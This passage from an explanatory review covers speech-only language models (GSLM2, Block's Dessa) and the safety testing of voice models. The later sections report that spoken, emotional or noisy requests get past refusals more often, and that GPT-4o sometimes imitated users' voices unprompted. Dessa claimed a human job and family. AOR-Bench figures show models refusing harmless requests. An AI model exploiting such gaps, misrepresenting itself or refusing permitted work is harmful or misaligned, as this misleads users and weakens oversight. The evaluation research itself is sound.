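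For the paired tests, GSLM2's developers used the six separate heads and scored only units that differed from the one before. When they scored the 6,000-hour model with its generative head instead, sWuggy fell from 76.3 to 66.7, sBLIMP from 67.2 to 56.3 and Topic StoryCloze from 78.9 to 61.7. They think the easy predictions of repeated units dilute the score, and ignoring repeats matches how others score single-stream models. But the published figures come from the six heads, which don't choose the sounds when GSLM2 speaks.

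### Results at 6 million hours

The first four rows of this table compare models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on the same audiobooks, either as audio or as transcripts. The last row shows the largest GSLM2, which has 6.5 billion parameters. It was trained on 6 million hours of English conversation from a public collection and recordings licensed from two companies.

| Model | Hours of speech | sWuggy | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Spoken StoryCloze |
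|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SpidR units | 60,000 | 73.9 | 62.4 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| SpidR 2.0, one stream | 60,000 | 76.7 | 69.6 | 81.0 | 56.2 |
| GSLM2 | 60,000 | 79.3 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 57.6 |
| Text model | 60,000, as transcripts | 83.8 | 71.5 | 89.2 | 54.6 |
| GSLM2, largest | 6 million | 80.7 | 72.9 | 90.5 | 63.2 |

These are the best results for any speech-only model. The 1.2-billion-parameter version beat the speech-only Moshi on all four tests after training on less than 1% as much speech. The largest version also beat every speech-text model in Higuchi and colleagues' comparison, whose best scores on the first three tests were 77.9, 62.3 and 86.8. That comparison leaves out SIMS, which scored higher on Spoken StoryCloze, at 66.7.

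Increasing the training audio from 60,000 hours to 6 million raised the score on the easier story test by six points, but vocabulary and grammar scores by little more than one. Some of this may be due to the switch from audiobooks to conversation. Scores on the harder story test remain weak, but the matched text model did no better on it at 60,000 hours, so learning from sound can't be the only cause.

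Current commercial systems score much higher. Higuchi and colleagues played both recordings of each pair to several of them and asked which was better. GPT-Realtime-2 got 91.0% on the grammar pairs and 99.6% on the harder stories, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 88.1% and 99.4%. Answering a question is a different task from assigning probabilities, but a 36-point gap on the stories is hard to attribute to that difference.

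### From four orders of magnitude to two

To compare how quickly the models learn, Higuchi and colleagues averaged the scores on sWuggy, sBLIMP and Topic StoryCloze, subtracted the result from 100 to get an error rate, and fitted a power law to five amounts of conversational speech:

error = a × N^(−g)

N is the number of hours, a sets the overall level, and g determines how fast the error falls. With ten times the data, the error is multiplied by 10^(−g). For GSLM2, g is 0.060 and 10^(−0.060) is 0.87, so the error falls by 13%.

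| Model | g | Fall in error with 10× data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SpidR units | 0.040 | 9% | about 34 million times |
| SpidR 2.0, one stream | 0.055 | 12% | about 300,000 times |
| GSLM2 | 0.060 | 13% | about 100,000 times |
| Text model | 0.073 | 15% | about 13,000 times |

The largest GSLM2 averages 81.4, an error of 18.6. By this law, 60 million hours would reduce the error to about 16.2. The researchers enlarged the model whenever they added data, so the forecast also assumes a larger model.

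The new units account for most of the faster learning, raising g by 0.016. The six streams raised it by only 0.005 and mainly lowered the error by a similar proportion at every scale. Performance improves fastest on stories, with g at 0.116 on Topic StoryCloze, so ten times the data removes about 23% of the errors there, compared with only about 10% on sWuggy.

The same law can also express a difference in error as a difference in data. At 6 million hours, a model with the original SpidR units would need roughly 10,000 times more speech to match the text model. GSLM2 would need roughly 100 times more, or about 600 million hours, which is several times the audio used to train MiMo-Audio. GSLM2 makes about a third more errors than the text model, but under this law, 100 times more data reduces errors by a factor of only 1.32 (100^0.060).

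The gap also widens with scale, though much more slowly than it did for GSLM2's predecessor. Each time the text model's data grows tenfold, GSLM2's data must grow by a factor of 10^(0.073/0.060), or about 16, to keep up. With the original SpidR units, the factor would be about 67.

The text model in these comparisons is the same size as GSLM2 and learned only from machine transcripts of the same recordings, so it is a fair baseline for measuring how much a model loses by learning from sound instead of text. It is still a modest model, and matching it would not mean matching a frontier LLM. At the paper's rate of 4.45 text tokens per second, 6 million hours of recordings come to about 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the FineWeb collection. GSLM2 took about five times as much compute to train as the text model.

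### Word endings remain difficult

Accidental clues in the sBLIMP recordings may have inflated GSLM2's grammar score, which looks like its best result because it slightly exceeds the text model's at 60,000 hours. The synthetic voice read some capitalised words, such as "WHO", letter by letter, and these words tended to be in the ungrammatical sentences. When the researchers gave a text model Whisper's transcripts of the recordings instead of the original sentences, its score rose from 66.8 to 71.0. Transcription normally adds errors, so the rise suggests that the clues survived in the transcripts. Since sBLIMP makes up a third of the average used to estimate the data gap, the true gap may be larger than two orders of magnitude.

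A newer test gives a less flattering picture. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) is a set of written sentence pairs for checking what a model has learned about rare words. Its designers build it from the model's own training text, so they know how often the model has met each word. Higuchi and colleagues made a spoken version with three tasks, each of which swaps words between two good sentences:

- WordSwap tests meaning, with results such as "The boat is sleeping on the mat."
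- InflectionSwap tests word forms, as in "He couldn't sleeping last night."
- AgreementSwap tests singular and plural, as in "The strategists analyzes."

| Task | GSLM2, 60,000 hours | Text model, 60,000 hours | Gap at 600 hours | Gap at 6,000 hours | Gap at 60,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | 79.5 | 87.3 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| InflectionSwap | 78.5 | 94.2 | 12.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
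| AgreementSwap | 69.9 | 85.4 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 15.5 |

On the two grammar tasks, the gap between GSLM2 and the text model widens with more data. The trend is only suggestive because the test changes with the training set, but the gaps of more than 15 points at 60,000 hours are large. GSLM2 trails on inflection and agreement even when the words are common, probably because an ending such as "s" is short and quiet in speech but as clear as any other letter in writing.

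Speech models also trail text models in other languages. Models trained on 6,000 hours of European Parliament speeches scored 69.4 on grammar pairs in French and 72.3 in German, compared with 95.0 and 88.9 for text models. These recordings are noisier than audiobooks, which also contributes to the gap. In English, the gap in vocabulary grew from 3.2 points with audiobooks to 11.4 with the parliamentary speeches.

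### What the generated speech shows

Like GSLM, GSLM2 loses most of the speaker's voice and intonation and always speaks in the same voice. It is worse than AudioLM in this respect, and it has none of the emotional range of Apple's model.

Higuchi and colleagues judged GSLM2's output from transcripts. The models continued three-second prompts for up to ten seconds, a speech recogniser transcribed the continuations, and a text model measured the transcripts' perplexity. A second text model rated relevance, coherence and fluency from 1 to 5. At a temperature of 1, the 60,000-hour GSLM2 had a perplexity of 51 and a rating of 3.60, slightly better than the 66 and 3.27 of the text model used for comparison.

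Lowering the temperature to 0.8 reduced GSLM2's perplexity to 41, compared with about 70 for real speech passed through the same units and decoder. The lower figure means only that the generated speech was more predictable, not that it was better. The ratings are more believable, as real speech got about 4.5. Neither measure covers how the speech sounds, and both count any mistake by the decoder or recogniser against the model.

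Transcripts can cause problems in the paired tests as well. A cascade of Whisper and a text model trained on transcripts of 6,000 hours of speech scored 71.5 on sWuggy and 77.4 on Topic StoryCloze, below GSLM2's 76.3 and 78.9. One reason is that Whisper sometimes transcribes an invented word as a real one, which removes the difference that sWuggy tests, whereas a model that learns directly from speech needs no transcript.

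### Better representations or added text

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Ramapuram and colleagues doubted that more scale would help with existing representations, but they named a new representation as one way forward, and GSLM2 uses one. GSLM2's scores are strong evidence that much of the earlier gap came from poor units, because the comparisons keep the recordings and model size the same and change only the units and how the model combines them.

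Apple's group found that generated speech lost coherence over a minute. The Meta group tested continuations of about 30 words, so its results don't show that GSLM2 has solved this problem. GSLM2 has no pJSD score and Apple's models have no scores on the paired tests, so they can't be compared directly. A useful next step would be to have GSLM2 generate a minute or more of speech from the same prompts as a matched text model, and compare how soon each loses track of the subject.

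The case for adding text is that it improves speech models faster than adding more speech does. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) gives a common reason for using text during training, the limited performance of pure speech models on linguistic content. Chou and colleagues compared otherwise similar models with 456 million parameters. Training on text and speech together reduced the perplexity of the generated speech from 182 to 53, while training on 4.5 times as much speech, without text, reduced it only to 149. If each further 4.5-fold increase reduced perplexity by the same proportion, reaching 53 would take around 10,000 times the original amount of speech. Two measurements are too few for a reliable forecast, and these models didn't have GSLM2's units, but the difference is large.

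Better units and added text also solve different problems. Better units narrow the gap in learning efficiency between speech and text models. GSLM2 has narrowed it considerably for vocabulary and simple stories, but not for word endings. Better units can't add information that nobody mentions in the recordings, but text can. Languages without a written form have no text to add, so of the two, only better units are an option. Developers who want an English model that knows facts and can reason will probably keep using text, even if the gap in learning efficiency disappears.

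## October 2026: Dessa, a conversation model trained only on speech

GSLM2 does well on listening tests but always speaks in the same voice, with little of the prompt's intonation. A month before Meta's researchers reported GSLM2, the payments company Block presented Dessa, a speech-only model with a very expressive voice but no test scores. Block named the model after a Toronto startup whose former members founded the small lab that built it. The lab reports directly to Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Block and Twitter.

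### What Block released

Block's announcement page, *Dessa*, describes a full-duplex model that takes in and produces sound. Block says it trained Dessa from scratch on human conversation, with no text and no pretrained models, on one GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia system with 72 graphics processors. Block also says Dessa generates speech faster than real time and runs on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip.

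On 23 October 2026, Block published six captioned recordings, and team lead Ragavan Thurairatnam posted more on X. Block offered early access to a small group of safety researchers, while the public could otherwise only join a waiting list, according to SmartArena's *Block ukázal hlasovú AI Dessa trénovanú bez textu* (2026). The announcement includes no paper or benchmark and doesn't give the size of the model or its training data. SmartArena adds that the languages in the recordings and the model's accuracy on facts are unknown. Three days after the launch, Guyot wrote in *Cette IA apprend à parler sans savoir lire* (2026) that Dessa's performance still needed independent verification. No technical report or outside test seems to have appeared since.

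Training on one system could involve a lot of compute. At 40% of its rated speed, a GB200 NVL72 performs about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. It would perform the 10²¹ operations of the largest compute budget in Apple's scaling study in about four hours. A month of training would come to nearly 2 × 10²³ operations, twice what Moshi's developers used for their text model. Block hasn't said how long it trained Dessa. The laptop sets only a loose limit on the model's size, because an M4 Max machine can have up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for tens of billions of parameters.

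Block believes that Dessa is the first AI trained only on human speech that can hold a realistic live conversation. The claim has to be this narrow because Meta AI presented GSLM in 2021 as learning from raw audio without text, and dGSLM produced laughter and backchannels in 2022. However, GSLM couldn't converse, dGSLM generated both sides of a call, and Moshi learned from text, so Block may well be right if it trained Dessa as it says.

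A technical report would help to confirm that Dessa was trained only on speech. Text can influence a speech model through its encoder, though "no pretrained models" implies that Block trained its own. Text can also influence the recordings, for example if some are synthetic voices reading written stories, though that would contradict Block's description. Less obviously, developers can use a speech recogniser to decide which recordings to keep, which would give text some influence on the training data even if the model never received a transcript.

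Every demo so far comes from Block (The News International, *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text*, 2026), and Croucher calls them "hand-picked" (*The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, 2026). Block says the recordings are live and nobody steers Dessa. If so, the demos are unscripted, but Block could still have chosen which ones to release. If a behaviour occurs in only 5% of conversations, a team that records 60 conversations has about a 95% chance of capturing it at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The demos can therefore show that Dessa sometimes does something, but not how often or why.

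### Laughing and speaking up

In a conversation about the release, Dessa laughs in the middle of a sentence. Block says it laughs the moment something is funny, while other models wait for the speaker to finish before laughing.

A model can laugh at the right moment without understanding the joke. dGSLM laughed about as often as real callers did, although its dialogues made little sense. In ordinary conversation, people often laugh after a change in pitch, a short pause or another person's laugh, and a model can learn these cues from sound alone. To test whether Dessa relies on them, researchers could record jokes in a flat voice and dull sentences in the voice of someone telling a joke, then play it each recording many times. If Dessa laughed mainly at the dull sentences, it would be responding to the delivery rather than the words.

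Block also reports that Dessa gets louder when someone asks it to speak up, and adds, "Nobody taught it that." Nobody may have trained it separately for the task, but people ask each other to speak up fairly often, and a louder voice usually comes next in a recording. A model trained to predict the next sound could learn the response from those examples. Or the person in the clip may have spoken louder while asking, and Dessa may have matched the volume.

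Asking Dessa in a whisper to speak up, and asking it loudly to speak quietly, would test whether it follows the words or matches the speaker's volume. A harder test would use an instruction that hardly ever occurs in conversation, such as speaking louder only when saying a number. Even if Dessa passed, that wouldn't show that the ability is emergent, because Block has published no results for smaller versions.

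### A film title and a guessing game

In another clip, a person forgets the title of a film and Dessa supplies it. Langumier (2026), in *« Je n’ai jamais entendu quelque chose d’artificiel qui sonnait si… humain »*, suggests the film is by Christopher Nolan. Block remarks that Dessa knows a surprising amount for a model that learned all its facts from raw audio.

This is probably the most interesting of the recordings, because speech-only models have been weak on factual knowledge. To supply the right title, Dessa has to associate it with a description of the film. But people often talk about popular films, and often struggle to remember the title when they do, so this is about the easiest kind of fact to learn from speech.

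Researchers could ask about films ranging from famous to obscure, describe them in unusual words, and include a few invented ones. A steep fall in accuracy for less popular films would suggest that Dessa has learned mainly what people mention often. If it also confidently gave titles for the invented films, it would be completing the sentence whether or not it had an answer. Testing Dessa on Llama Questions would also allow a direct comparison with GSLM, AudioLM and Moshi.

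*Check Out the Many Uncanny, Human-ish Voices From Block's New AI Model* (Caffier, 2026) describes a game in which a Block intern thinks of everyday objects and Dessa tries to guess them. Dessa guesses correctly on the first try twice in a row, then keeps guessing after the intern says it has won.

The correct guesses are hard to interpret without knowing how many games the team recorded and how much the clues gave away. The mistake is more informative, because Block had no obvious reason to choose a clip that showed it. In a guessing game, one guess usually follows another, and that pattern may have influenced Dessa's next words more than being told the game was over. Caffier regards this as a typical limit of AI comprehension. Playing a hundred games would show how often Dessa stops when it should, and how many guesses it needs compared with a person given the same clues. Longer conversations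 are worth testing too, because Apple's largest model also sounded natural but soon lost coherence.

### Reacting to emotional news

In one clip, someone surprises Dessa for an anniversary, and it gasps "oh my god" under its breath and answers with what Block says sounds like teary gratitude. In another, Dessa gives life advice, and Block says it sounds genuinely empathetic.

In the anniversary clip, the speaker announces good news and probably sounds excited, so the clip doesn't show whether Dessa is responding to the words or continuing the emotional tone. The SALMon results suggest that continuing a tone is much easier than matching tone to meaning.

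A useful test would make the words and the voice disagree:

| Words | Voice | Reply based on the words | Reply based on the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've planned a trip for our anniversary" | Excited | Delighted | Delighted |
| "I've planned a trip for our anniversary" | Sobbing | Delighted | Concerned |
| "I lost my job today" | Cheerful | Concerned | Delighted |

The first row resembles Block's clip, where both explanations predict the same reply, but in the other two rows they predict different replies. A person would probably notice the mismatch and ask about it. If Dessa did this regularly, it would be good evidence that it combines the two kinds of information.

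Block's safety argument for Dessa depends on this ability. Block asks readers to imagine someone in serious pain while a voice assistant fails to notice and keeps talking, but describes no recording of Dessa noticing that a person is in pain.

### A job, a wife and a baby

In another clip Caffier describes, Dessa speaks in a different voice. Asked how it is doing, it says that it's tired and has to go to work picking produce, and it talks about a wife and a newborn son named Darius Johnson.

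None of this is true, but it doesn't follow that Dessa is trying to deceive anyone or has a mistaken belief about itself. It learned to predict recordings of people, who talk about their jobs and families when asked how they are doing, so it answers the same question with details of a human life. Developers of commercial assistants usually train them to say that they are AI, but Block doesn't mention doing this and says that Dessa chooses its own voice and personality.

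If this explanation is right, the life story will change from one conversation to the next. Researchers could start 100 new conversations with the same question and compare the answers. If Dessa gave the same job and family every time, something in its training must have fixed them. Researchers could also ask for the baby's name again ten minutes later, to see whether Dessa keeps its story consistent within a conversation, and ask directly whether it is an AI.

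Caffier says the voice in this clip has the cadence of an African American man. A model can learn stereotypes from the way voices, names and jobs occur together in recordings. One clip isn't enough to tell whether Dessa has done so, but researchers could check by comparing the jobs in its self-descriptions across different voices.

### "Hundreds of times fewer words"

Block says Dessa learned language from hundreds of times fewer words than LLMs do. The News International reports this as "thousands of times fewer", possibly confusing it with Block's separate statement that a spoken word takes thousands of times more bytes than a written one.

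Block hasn't published the size of its training data, so the following comparison is only an illustration. It compares 6 million hours of speech, the amount used to train the largest GSLM2, with a text collection of 15 trillion tokens. It assumes 9,000 spoken words an hour, four text tokens for every three words, and six bytes per written word.

| | 6 million hours of speech | 15 trillion text tokens | Comparison |
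|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 54 billion | about 11 trillion | speech has about 200 times fewer |
| Uncompressed data | about 690 terabytes | about 68 terabytes | speech has about 10 times more |

So "hundreds of times fewer" is plausible for a speech collection of this size. A corpus with 200 to 900 times fewer words than this text collection would contain roughly 1.4 to 6 million hours of speech. Dessa's training data could fall outside that range, because Block doesn't say which LLM it means.

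Using fewer words doesn't make Dessa a more efficient learner. Efficiency is the amount of data a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and Dessa has no published measure of performance. LLM developers use trillions of words because they want models that can do far more than hold a conversation, and Block itself jokes that LLMs also have to learn C++. Fluent English takes far fewer words. OpenAI's GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs in 2019 after training on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 7 billion words, an eighth of the number in the speech column.

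The better comparison is between models trained on the same material, and in that comparison GSLM2 still needed far more data than a text model. Dessa may be better or worse than GSLM2, but nothing Block has published suggests that Dessa reverses this result.

Block is right that Dessa also had to learn accents, breathing, emotion and when to interrupt, which a word count doesn't include. Block's example is the sentence "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code", whose meaning depends on which word the speaker stresses. A text model trained on transcripts doesn't have to learn this, so comparing the two on language alone would understate what Dessa learned. But the recordings also supply far more data per word, as the bottom row of the table shows. Much of that extra data is redundant. MiMo-Audio's codec, for instance, reduces a second of speech to 1,550 bits. At this speaking rate, that is about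 78 bytes per word, still 13 times the size of the written word.

Block also compares Dessa with babies. A four-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 waking hours, many of them without anyone talking. Six million hours is more than 340 times as long. If Dessa's training data is anywhere near that size, the model shows that a machine can learn conversation from sound, but not that it learns as a child does.

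Block's open questions include how efficiently models like Dessa learn language and facts compared with text models, how efficiently they can learn new languages, and what kinds of in-context learning they can do. Answering the first question would require a text model trained on transcripts of the same conversations. For new languages, researchers could continue Dessa's training with increasing amounts of Igbo speech, for example, and compare it with a model that starts from random weights. For in-context learning, they could repeat the 2023 test that GSLM failed, using labelled recordings in the prompt. That test would be more interesting with Dessa because, if it can converse as claimed, a person could explain the task aloud before giving the examples.

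### How people responded

Most early coverage focused on Dessa's voice. TechCrunch reported that it sounded eerily human. Caffier thought ChatGPT sounded "downright robotic" beside it and cited The Verge on how Dessa processes audio directly. Users' reactions were mixed, according to The News International's *Jack Dorsey’s Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren’t happy* (2026). Block also published a conversation between Dessa and GPT-Live-1, the voice model behind ChatGPT Live. A single conversation chosen by one of the two developers is a poor basis for ranking the models, and Block notes that GPT-Live-1's developer hasn't reviewed Dessa.

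A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *推特创始人做了个“不识字”的AI，却很会说话* (2026), argues that it is hard to judge how far Block's approach can go because Block has not published the training details or model size. It contrasts Dessa with Grok Voice 3.0, which xAI released at about the same time and which combines speech with a text model's reasoning. By xAI's own figures, its voice system takes about 20,000 customer calls a day for the satellite internet service Starlink and resolves around 70% without a human. Block has shown nothing comparable, though it presents Dessa as research, not a product.

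Croucher, writing in Newsweek, sees possible benefits for lonely people and for elderly callers to health lines, but worries most about fraud. People used to be able to tell from a robotic voice that they weren't talking to a person. Croucher also draws on a 2012 argument by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research about why email scammers tell absurd stories. Scammers have to spend time on every reply, so an outlandish story helps them by putting off everyone except the most gullible. An AI that can talk to any number of people at almost no cost removes the need for this filter, so scammers can target everyone.

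The argument is convincing for voice AI in general, but less so for Dessa in its current form. A scam call has to stick to a story and lead to a request for money. Block says that nobody steers what Dessa says, and in the guessing game it didn't recognize that it had won. Croucher's examples, an imitation of Marco Rubio's voice in 2025 and robocalls in Joe Biden's voice in 2024, used earlier technology. A text model connected to a cloned voice is easier to direct and already sounds convincing to many people. The risk from Dessa would grow if someone found a way to control its words and choose its voice. Choosing the voice is clearly possible for a speech-only model, since AudioLM could already copy a stranger's voice.

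The team also faced this problem in 2019, when the original Dessa startup built an imitation of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice. It withheld the model, warning that someone could use such technology to impersonate a politician and sway an election.

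## 2024–2026: Testing speech models for safety

Companies already had large collections of written safety tests when they released models that people could talk to. The quickest way to test the new models was to have a machine read those tests aloud. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers the risks of the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, describes how this method worked and some of what it missed.

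### Reading written tests aloud

OpenAI used its speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, to convert prompts from its text tests into speech for GPT-4o. The model answered in speech, and a classifier built for text checked a transcript of each answer. Some prompts asked for harmful material, which the model should refuse to provide, and others were harmless requests that it should answer.

| | Text | Speech |
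|---|---|---|
| Avoided an unsafe answer | 95% | 93% |
| Avoided refusing a harmless request | 81% | 82% |

OpenAI concluded that refusals learned in text carried over well to speech. An appendix to the system card gives higher scores on the first measure, 99% for text and 100% for speech. Speech therefore looks slightly safer than text in the appendix, though it looks slightly less safe in the other table. The card doesn't give the number of prompts behind either result.

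OpenAI also listed weaknesses in the method. A synthesiser reads code and equations badly, so a wrong answer may be due to the synthesiser. Synthesised speech also lacks much of the intonation, background noise and crosstalk of real calls. A transcript of the answer doesn't show whether the model spoke in a strange voice or added sound effects.

When OpenAI repeated its safety tests with 27 English voices from many countries, it found no difference in GPT-4o's refusals. But it saw anecdotal evidence that poor-quality audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe. The evidence came from staff and more than 100 outside testers, who spoke with the model freely instead of playing it prepared recordings.

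### Answering in the user's voice

On rare occasions during testing, GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. Its system card doesn't explain why, but a model trained to continue audio could easily do this. In 2022, AudioLM could already continue an unfamiliar speaker's speech in the same voice from a three-second sample. A conversational model also has to learn that the next turn belongs to someone else.

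A written test can't reveal when a model speaks in the wrong voice, because the words may be acceptable. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only a few preset voices and added a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it. If the voice deviates from the chosen preset, the system ends the conversation. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier detected every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages.

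### What the newest card measures

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the full-duplex models that replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026. OpenAI built new tests for them instead of reusing its old text prompts. One set uses recordings from people who agreed to share their conversations, and the other uses synthetic speech, with prompts written to cover difficult and rare cases. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are safer.

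| Category | Real users, old model | Real users, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, old model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The choice of prompts favours the new model. OpenAI built the real-user test around cases the old models had handled badly, and aimed the synthetic test at areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. A new model that was no safer overall might still do better on these prompts, because it would make its mistakes on different ones.

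The score for emotional reliance rose on synthetic prompts but fell on real ones, though OpenAI notes that the fall isn't statistically significant. It also says that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to them.

These scores reflect the whole product more than the speech model itself, because the tests allowed GPT-Live to pass difficult work to OpenAI's text models. OpenAI also says it transcribes the real recordings before generating the responses, so it is unclear whether the model receives the user's audio or only the transcript.

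Outside testers and staff also spoke to the models with OpenAI's additional safeguards switched off. Their tests included childlike voices, scams, impersonation and distorted audio. The models already complied with OpenAI's rules on voice cloning and impersonation at the start, so the company concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documents for 38 models that take in speech and follow instructions. The documents for only 11 models gave details of a safety evaluation, and three of those evaluations covered a language besides English.

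### When a gap between text and speech is real

Comparing text with speech is more informative when researchers give the model the same requests in both forms and keep track of each one. Suppose they put 400 harmful requests to a model, once in writing and once aloud, with these invented results:

| | Refused in speech | Not refused in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in text | 300 | 32 |
| Not refused in text | 12 | 56 |

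The model refuses 332 requests in text (83%) and 312 in speech (78%), a gap of five points. The 356 requests that got the same result both times tell us nothing about which form is safer, so McNemar's test uses only the other 44. If the form made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall either way, like the toss of a coin, and we would expect about 22 of each. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

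χ² = (32 − 12)² / (32 + 12) = 400 / 44 ≈ 9.1

If the form made no difference, a value this large would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 1.8 to 8.2 points. If the researchers had kept only the two totals and treated them as separate samples, the same five-point gap would have given a p-value of about 0.07, which most researchers would not count as significant. Pairing removes the variation caused by some requests being easier to refuse than others, but it requires the result for each request, which OpenAI's 2024 card doesn't include.

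From this result, the researchers can conclude that the model refuses requests like these less often when this synthetic voice reads them, but not why. The model might have misheard some words, or its safety training might work less well on speech. The result may not hold for other voices. The test also assumes that the requests are independent, so 400 requests made by rewording 100 requests four times each would be weaker evidence than 400 independent ones.

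A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since a model that misunderstands a dangerous request may give a useless answer. Researchers should run the same test on harmful answers as well as refusals.

### Models differ on whether speech is riskier

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, tested ten models on 520 harmful requests. A synthesiser read each one in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three strengths, which made 8,320 recordings. At least three people had to agree on the emotion and its strength before the researchers kept a recording. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer both followed the request and contained harmful information. Here are the shares of harmful answers for six of the models:

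| Model | Text | Speech, average of six emotions | Lowest and highest emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5% | 73.6% | 70.8–81.0% |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2% | 68.2% | 64.0–71.8% |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0% | 15.1% | 12.8–17.5% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4% | 3.4% | 2.8–4.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 3.1–8.0% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that safety training is more vulnerable in speech. Six of their ten models gave more harmful answers in speech, but the other four gave fewer.

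Their results also show why counting refusals can mislead. When a smaller version of SALMONN received the requests as speech instead of text, the share it failed to refuse rose from 20% to 87%, but the share of harmful answers rose only from 24% to 28%. Most of the requests it stopped refusing apparently got answers that would not help anyone do harm.

Savoldi and colleagues call this kind of answer "safe by accident" and count it separately. They also used real voices, recording volunteers from seven European institutions as they read harmful requests and stereotypes in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In one version, a short written question followed the spoken harmful statement. In the other, all the words were written and the audio contained only silence or noise.

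Eight models gave harmful answers more often when the harmful content was spoken than when it was written. The share of harmful answers was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages combined. GPT-realtime-2, OpenAI's voice model for developers, was the safest overall, but 9.9% of its answers were safe by accident. A later version that understood speech better could give harmful answers in some of those cases unless its refusals also improved. The comparison between speech and text is imperfect because only the spoken version splits the request between two channels.

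*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, giving eight models the same requests in text, in clean speech, and in speech with varied speakers and background sounds. The models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of them in clean speech and 82.5% in written English. Deliberate attacks could still overcome these refusals in both speech and text.

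Safety carries over from text to speech better for some kinds of request than for others. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to repeat, format or save details such as account numbers, it disclosed them in 23.9% of written cases and 77.7% of spoken ones. Some of these disclosures may not be real failures, since a caller might want an assistant to read a number back, but that doesn't explain why the model discloses more when the same request is spoken.

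*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found smaller differences, and their direction varied by model. Microsoft's Phi4 gave more toxic answers to audio prompts, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that is safe in text will be safe in speech, or apply a fixed correction to its text scores to predict its safety in speech.

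### Emotion and accent

Feng and colleagues found that models differed in which speaker emotion led to the most harmful answers. MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers to 8.0% of angry requests and 3.3% of neutral ones, but SpeechGPT and the smaller SALMONN did worst when the speaker sounded neutral.

Feng and colleagues also report that moderate emotion usually causes more harm than strong emotion, but their figures support this only weakly. For each model, they examined the emotion that had produced the most harmful answers, and medium strength was clearly the worst for five of the ten models. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, the difference between low and medium is about one request out of 520.

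A speaker's voice can also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them when the voice was male and 41.8% when it was female, with the words and background unchanged. Emotion mattered less, with Gemini 2.5 refusing 65.8% in a neutral voice, 67.3% in a fearful one and 68.5% in a happy one. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni less often.

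*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on more than 4,420 recordings, covering fairness, safety, privacy, false descriptions of sounds, noisy conditions and impersonation. Commercial models resisted harmful requests better than open ones but remained sensitive to highly emotional speech.

Li and colleagues tested fairness with 840 synthetic recordings of about 20 seconds each. Models had to make decisions about hiring, university admissions and loans, or respond to stereotypes, while the speaker's voice or surroundings varied. On a scale where 1 means equal treatment, the models averaged 0.26 on decisions and 0.33 on stereotypes. GPT-4o Audio scored 0.93 on stereotypes but 0.26 on decisions, so a model that avoids repeating stereotypes can still make biased decisions. Li and colleagues also found that accent and emotion could produce stronger biases than age or gender.

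This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's refusals didn't vary across 27 voices. Refusing a dangerous request and choosing between job applicants are different tasks, and good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the other.

### When only the voice signals a risk

All the harmful requests described so far would look harmful in writing. Wang and colleagues also tested requests that become risky only because of the audio. A child might ask how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech might ask how to start a car and drive off. The researchers checked that each transcript was harmless and reminded the models that the voice and background could matter.

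A response passed if it mentioned the warning sign and either gave a warning or declined to help. The researchers also gave three text models the same words plus a written note, such as "The speaker is a child", and used the safest of the three results as a reference.

| What the recording reveals | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Text models with a written note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 0.0% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
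| The speaker is agitated | 0.0% | 16.3% | 88.8% |
| The speaker is slurring | 2.7% | 76.1% | 100.0% |
| A child is nearby | 0.0% | 42.5% | 99.5% |

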